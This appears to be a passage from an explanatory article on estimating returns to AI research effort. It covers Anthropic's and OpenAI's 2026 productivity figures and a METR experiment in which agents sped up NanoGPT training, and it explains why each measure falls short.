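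Anthropic's other figures for 2026 mostly describe research effort, not progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They also cite a comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. These figures aren't enough to calculate r, because neither measures how much more efficient Anthropic's algorithms became. If lines of code overstate the growth in effort, an estimate of r based on them would be too low.

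OpenAI's figures show how large such an error could be. The company reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this out of their calculation because they don't know what fraction of spending goes to these agents. If it were a tenth, and everything else grew threefold a year, effort would have grown about 2.6-fold in those six months instead of 1.7-fold. With the same progress in algorithms, r would be about 0.6 instead of 1. The formula assumes steady growth, so it is unreliable when growth changes this suddenly.

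Experiments could measure returns more directly. In one that Cunningham and colleagues describe, run at METR, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. People who had contributed such improvements estimated that human labor cost roughly $2,500 per 1% speedup. The agents' first improvements cost less than that, but their progress leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human effort kept producing gains. To check the agents' intermediate solutions, METR reran them, and the project's maintainer judged whether he could merge them. The agents' progress curve came from a single run, so another attempt might level off earlier or later. The checks remove much of the luck from the measured speedups, but they don't show whether the same changes would help a larger model.
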